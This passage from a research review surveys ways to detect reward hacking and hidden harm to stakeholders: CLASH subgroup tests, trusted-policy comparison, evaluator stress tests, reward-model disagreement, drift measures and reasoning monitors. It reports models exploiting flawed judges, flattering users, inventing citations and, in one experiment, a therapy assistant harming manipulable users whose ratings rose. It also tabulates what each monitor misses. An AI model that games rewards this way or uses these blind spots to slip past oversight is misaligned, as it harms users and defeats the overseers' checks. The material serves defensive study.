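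The test did not detect the harm because averaging over all participants diluted it to a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 participants so far, that is about 1.6 times the uncertainty in the estimate, below the 2.37 the test required. Among the 100 participants in the harmed group alone, the same harm is 5 times the uncertainty.

Adam and colleagues' method, CLASH, tries to find that group. It first uses a model called a causal forest to estimate the treatment's effect on each participant from characteristics such as age or region. It then weights each participant by the estimated chance that the treatment harmed them by more than a minimum amount. Suppose the minimum is 0.1 and the uncertainty in each estimate is 0.2. A participant with an estimated harm of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with an estimated harm of zero gets 0.31. Once more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.05,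 the second participant's weight falls to 0.02. Finally, CLASH runs the usual test on the weighted data, so the people who were probably harmed count most.

A search like this can easily find groups that only had bad luck. CLASH therefore estimates the effect on each participant from other people's results, so a participant's bad outcome cannot increase its own weight. Designers can apply the same principle without the software by splitting their data in half, searching one half for the group that lost most, and testing that group in the other half.

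In simulations with 4,000 participants, an eighth of whom were in the harmed group, CLASH detected large harms as often as a test given the group in advance. When the treatment harmed nobody, CLASH stopped no more trials than the standard test. Adam and colleagues also applied it to a technology company's trial of a software update on 500,000 users. The update made the product much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three and better in two. With checks after every 20,000 users, CLASH and a test run only on the worst region would both have stopped the trial at 40,000 users, and the standard test would have stopped it at 60,000.

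CLASH performed poorly with only 200 participants or as many as 500 recorded characteristics. It cannot find a group that the recorded characteristics do not distinguish. It also needs a randomly assigned comparison group, so a company that moves all its users to a new policy at once cannot use it.

A search for harm can succeed only if the outcome it tracks measures that harm. A search for falling user ratings would have missed the 2 per cent of users whom the therapy assistant learned to harm, because their ratings had gone up.

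### Keeping the measures out of the reward

When designers discover that a stakeholder has lost out, they will want to add that stakeholder's outcome to the reward. This may be the right decision, but the agent can then game that outcome, so it is no longer an independent check and the designers need a new measure to replace it. Burke and colleagues make the related point that a company can evaluate a system for many stakeholders without feeding all the results back to the algorithm.

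A measure can lose its value even if the agent never trains on it. Suppose a flawed training method has a 10 per cent chance of producing a policy that passes all the floors by luck. If the designers run it ten times and keep any policy that passes, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding one. Selecting runs this way is a weak form of optimisation. To guard against it, designers can keep a second set of outcome measures and check it only once, after choosing a policy.

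Stakeholders may also change their behaviour if they know how the system measures them. Burke and colleagues note that many firms already sell advice to video creators on how to do well with YouTube's algorithm. A platform could keep its measures secret, but creators could then not check whether the measures reflected their interests. How to publish results without inviting manipulation remains an open question.

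### Tests against known reward hacking

No published study appears to have tested whether monitoring each stakeholder's outcome separately detects known reward hacking, so the method's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. The closest evidence concerns a single true reward or several criteria. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tracked each component of their maths training separately, but they were examining a failure that had already happened, which is easier than detecting one during training.

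Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six automatic detectors for simulated tasks such as Atari games. Two of them compare the proxy reward with the true reward, and one of these raises an alarm if the correlation between them drops by more than 0.5. Shihab and colleagues tested the detectors on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. The detectors caught 81.7 per cent of the hacking, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct.

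The second figure would be lower where hacking is rarer. If a fifth of the labelled episodes contained hacking, the two figures imply that the detectors raised an alarm in about 5.6 per cent of the episodes without it. With the same error rates and hacking in only one episode in a hundred, about one alarm in eight would be correct. To compare the two rewards, designers must also be able to measure the true reward, which they can do in a game but seldom for people's interests.

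Wang and colleagues' experiment more closely resembles how current language models are trained. They recorded the judge's score with and without the deliberate flaw, so they could see the two scores diverge. They counted hacking as starting when the gap between the scores had grown and the rewarded habit had become common among the best-scoring answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight training runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The experiment doesn't test how well this rule detects hacking, because Wang and colleagues used the rule to define when hacking began.

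They did test other detectors against those dates. The detectors had access to at most the prompts, the answers and the flawed score, but not the score without the flaw. An AI agent that could compare early and late answers and run its own calculations detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged a few answers at each of 16 fixed points in training, missed three of the six. Only one of these monitors had access to the flawed score, so that access did not help. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure the rate of false alarms.

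## Detecting hacking when outcomes are not yet known

Some outcomes, such as end-of-term results, come too late to guide training, and some harms never appear in anyone's records. Designers can instead look for signs of hacking in what the agent does, in what changes its evaluator's scores, or in what a model writes as it reasons. These signs are available sooner than outcomes but are weaker evidence, because looking for unusual behaviour can flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones.

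### Comparing the agent with a trusted policy

Polynomaly, the detection task that Pan and colleagues released, gives a detector two policies. People have judged one of them, the trusted policy, to be acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector must classify the other as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. The policies come from the traffic and pandemic simulations, where networks of different sizes learned from the same flawed rewards. One researcher labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the team left out ambiguous cases. The trusted policy is always a small or medium-sized network.

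Their detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals, every ten steps in traffic and every step in the pandemic. At each pause, they compare how likely the two policies are to take each action in the situation the agent has reached. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance. Suppose a car on the ramp can only accelerate or brake, and that the trusted policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and the unknown policy with probability 0.1. The distance is then

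½ × [(√0.9 − √0.1)² + (√0.1 − √0.9)²] = 0.4

It is 0 when the two policies behave identically and 1 when they never choose the same action. The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two.

The detectors then reduce the distances from a run to one score, either their mean or their range. A traffic run has 270 steps, so it gives about 27 distances. If a policy differs from the trusted one by 0.4 once and otherwise matches it, the mean is 0.015 and the range is 0.4. If it differs by 0.1 every time, the mean is 0.1 and the range is 0. The mean is therefore better for detecting small, constant differences, and the range is better for detecting brief, large ones.

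The table shows how often each detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
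| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The two that used the mean did little better than guessing on the task where larger networks blocked the ramp. Using the range worked best on the pandemic task, perhaps because the larger network differed from the trusted one mainly at a few moments, when it tightened restrictions early. A designer with a new task would not know in advance which detector to use.

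The samples are also tiny. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so 81.0 per cent means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm). On the merging task with the wrong weights, all three detectors scored 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

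A comparison of this kind measures how far the agent's behaviour differs from the trusted policy's, not whether it is harmful. It could flag an agent that found a better way to merge, and it would miss a harmful habit that the agent shared with the trusted policy. Designers could add the detector's score to the training objective to discourage unusual behaviour, but the agent would then learn to lower that score, so the detector would have to stay accurate under that pressure. For a designer with several stakeholders, the detector's most useful output may be the individual distances between the two policies. If the largest distances occur when a car is on the ramp, the designer knows to check the journeys of drivers joining from the ramp.

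### Why tests on smaller models may give no warning

Designers cannot predict a large agent's behaviour by testing small agents and extending the trend if behaviour changes suddenly as agents get larger. In the merging task, an agent too weak to discover that it can block the ramp can improve only by merging more smoothly, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Results from such agents are equally consistent with a true reward that keeps rising and one that later drops, so no statistical method could use them to predict the drop.

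The agent may also switch to the exploit suddenly. A car that hesitates on the ramp before merging could slow the highway more than one that merges at once. If so, the agent would gain nothing by partly blocking the ramp, and its behaviour would change only when it could find the whole strategy.

Comparing a new agent with a trusted policy avoids this problem because it examines the agent directly, but designers have to train the new agent first. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolation alone cannot ensure safety. They recommend better methods for examining the inner workings of models, so that researchers can identify a new behaviour before it becomes dominant.

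### Stress-testing the evaluator

When a language model judges an agent's answers, designers can test what the judge is responding to. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each answer in two ways. One kind of rewriting changes the format, for example by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points, but keeps the content and the approximate length. The other paraphrases the answer or extracts its key information, but keeps the format. The judge scores five versions of each kind, and the test calculates

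format share = drop from changing format / (drop from changing format + drop from changing content)

where each drop is the average fall in the judge's score. A share above 0.6 counts as a sign of hacking.

In one example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. Its score fell by 0.08 when its format changed and by 0.15 when its content changed, which gives a format share of 0.35. A repetitive summary full of bullet points and headings got 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. Its score fell by 0.31 when its format changed and rose by 0.12 when its content changed. The test correctly flags this summary, but the formula gives a share of 1.63. Akter and colleagues state that the share always lies between 0 and 1, so the formula needs adjusting for cases where rewriting the content raises the score.

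The content changes are also a poor test of whether the judge rewards good content, because automatic checks require every rewritten answer to mean nearly the same as the original. That requirement makes sense for format changes, but with content changes, a drop may be small only because the content hardly changed.

Akter and colleagues tested the method while training language models on four tasks, such as summarising posts and answering questions with citations. People labelled 1,200 examples for comparison. The stress test was combined with two other detectors, one that tracks whether the judge's scores still correlate with people's and one that checks for correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. Together, the three detectors had a precision of 71.7 per cent and a recall of 75.2 per cent. The paper's headline figures are slightly higher, at 74.2 and 78.6 per cent, but they match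 the results for one summarisation setting. Removing the stress test lowered the F-1 score only from 0.734 to 0.694, so the other two detectors account for most of the performance.

The method adds only 2.1 per cent overhead to training. It also requires 100 human-checked samples at the start and about 25 minutes of human checking in a run with ten checkpoints. Akter and colleagues also report that alarms typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. This claim needs confirmation, because the alarms in their summarisation experiment came at the third and fourth checkpoints, while their published protocol reserves the first five for calibration and allows no alarms during them.

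The table shows the share of different kinds of hacking that each detector caught.

| Kind of hacking | Stress test | Correlation with people's scores | All detectors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test misses most hacking that does not depend on format, such as false claims, because removing bullet points does not change what an answer claims. Tracking the correlation between the reward and people's scores catches much more of this hacking, but only if people keep rating answers and can recognise the fault. The manipulable users in the therapy experiment liked what the assistant told them, so their ratings would have agreed with the reward.

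The first preprint of the 2026 paper was a reinforcement learning study by Shihab and colleagues, with a different title and design. The 2026 paper repeats that study's precision and recall as results for the stress test, with an overhead of 4.2 per cent. But it describes the same six detectors, and none of them changes one feature while holding another fixed, so the figures are poor evidence for the stress test.

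The same idea could show whether a reward depends on a particular stakeholder's outcome. A designer would make that outcome worse, hold everything else fixed and see whether the reward falls. In the traffic example, this would have exposed the faulty proxy before training, because a longer wait on the ramp does not lower the average speed. Akter and colleagues did not try this check, and it works only for stakeholders the designer thinks to include.

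### When reward models disagree

Designers who use RLHF can train several reward models on the same human judgements and track how much their scores differ. The scores tend to be similar for answers like those the raters saw. If the scores increasingly differ as policy training continues, the policy has probably moved towards answers that none of the reward models can score reliably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models differ. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the sample of text it learns from. They then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples like those they had trained on. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4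 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one of several reward models. At regular intervals, they had the policy write five summaries of each text and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the base policy was weak.

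Comparing raw scores across reward models would be misleading, because human comparisons determine only the difference between two answers' scores. One reward model might score two answers 1 and 0, and another might score them 11 and 10. Both models predict the same choices, although their scores are ten points apart. Designers can compare rankings instead, or put the scores on a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues did the latter by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

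Once the scores are comparable, suppose four of five models score an off-topic answer at −1 and the fifth scores it at 3. The standard deviation is 1.6, which could trigger an alarm. If all five score a long, evasive answer at 2, the standard deviation is zero and no alarm is triggered, even though the answer is bad.

Shared errors like this are common because reward models learn from the same judgements and are often built on the same language model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model agreed more with one another, so they were more likely to miss the same faults. Pretraining the models separately helped but did not solve the problem. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. All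 the reward models made similar errors about these answers, so adding more models of the same kind would not help.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces an action's reward when several estimates of its value disagree or when human annotators do. The method assumes that the average error in the reward can be large only where disagreement is large. Shared errors violate this assumption because they can be large without causing disagreement. The method cut hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in simple grid tasks, but the annotators were simulated, and the experiments measured prevention rather than detection. In Akter and colleagues' tests of detection, disagreement between reward models had an F-1 score of 0.687, compared with 0.534 for a detector based only on length and 0.734 for their combined method.

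Disagreement between reward models can show whose interests are at risk if each model learns from a different group's judgements, as in MaxMin-RLHF. If a policy raises one group's score and lowers another's, designers can see which group is losing, as far as that group's judgements reflect its interests. They can't see this from disagreement between models that all learn from everyone's pooled judgements.

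### Training on one component at a time

Li and colleagues used short training runs on single reward components to choose a primary one. Designers can also use these runs to check for warning signs before the main training begins. An unusually large change in the policy's behaviour, or drift, may point to an easy exploit.

Li and colleagues trained for 300 steps on each reward component and then had the model answer 256 new prompts. For each token in the answers, they took the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the base policy. They defined drift as the average over tokens, because the models' answers differed greatly in length. The secondary components produced 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness in the maths experiments, and 12 to 21 times as much in programming.

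The answers used to measure drift must come from the newly trained model. Suppose the base policy replies with a bare guess once in a thousand times, and training raises this to 90 per cent. If we treat each reply as a single choice, the drift is about 5.9. If the base policy had guessed only once in a million times, the drift would be about 12.1, so the measure reflects how unusual the new behaviour was for the base policy. Averaging over the base policy's own answers would give about 2.3 in both cases, because those answers almost never include the guess. When Li and colleagues averaged this way on the 4-billion-parameter model, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, which wrongly made brevity look safer.

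Drift alone does not establish whether a component is harmful. A reward for a new but useful format might change every answer and so cause high drift. Flattery that the base policy already produces half the time can become much more common with little drift. In the earlier example, where training raised agreement with false beliefs from 50 to 73 per cent, the same calculation gives a drift of only 0.11.

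Short runs can also miss exploits that take a long time to develop, as happened with the 30-billion-parameter model. Separate runs cannot reveal an exploit that increases the reward only when components are combined.

When each component represents a different party, designers could learn more from these runs by recording the outcomes for every party. At the reservoir, for example, an agent trained in simulation on only the farmers' component might repeatedly flood the shore. Designers would then see the conflict before anyone had chosen the weights.

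### Reading the model's reasoning

A monitor that reads a reasoning model's written reasoning may find a plan to exploit the grader before it affects anyone. Li and colleagues point out that finding such a plan does not show which reward component is responsible. The written reasoning may also be incomplete or false.

### What each detector can reveal

Designers can use alarms from these detectors only to decide when to investigate and, in some cases, where to look, because none of the detectors measures how a stakeholder has fared.

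| Detector | Input needed | Failure caught | Failure missed | Could it reveal which stakeholder is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted policy | A policy people have checked, and runs of the new policy | Actions the trusted policy would be unlikely to take | Harm that the trusted policy also causes | Indirectly, from the situations in which the policies differ most |
| Evaluator stress test | A judge that can score rewritten answers | High scores that depend on format | Most false claims, flattery and invented citations | Not in its published form, but possibly if designers vary one party's outcome at a time |
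| Disagreement between reward models | Several reward models, preferably with separate pretraining | Errors that only some of the models make | Errors that all the models share | Only if each model learned from a different group |
| Drift on each component alone | A short training run for each component | Easy exploits that greatly change the model's answers | Small shifts, slow exploits and those that need several components | Only if designers also record each party's outcome during the runs |
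| Monitoring of written reasoning | Reasoning that people or software can read | Plans that the model writes down | Plans that it leaves out or misstates | Only if the reasoning mentions the people affected |
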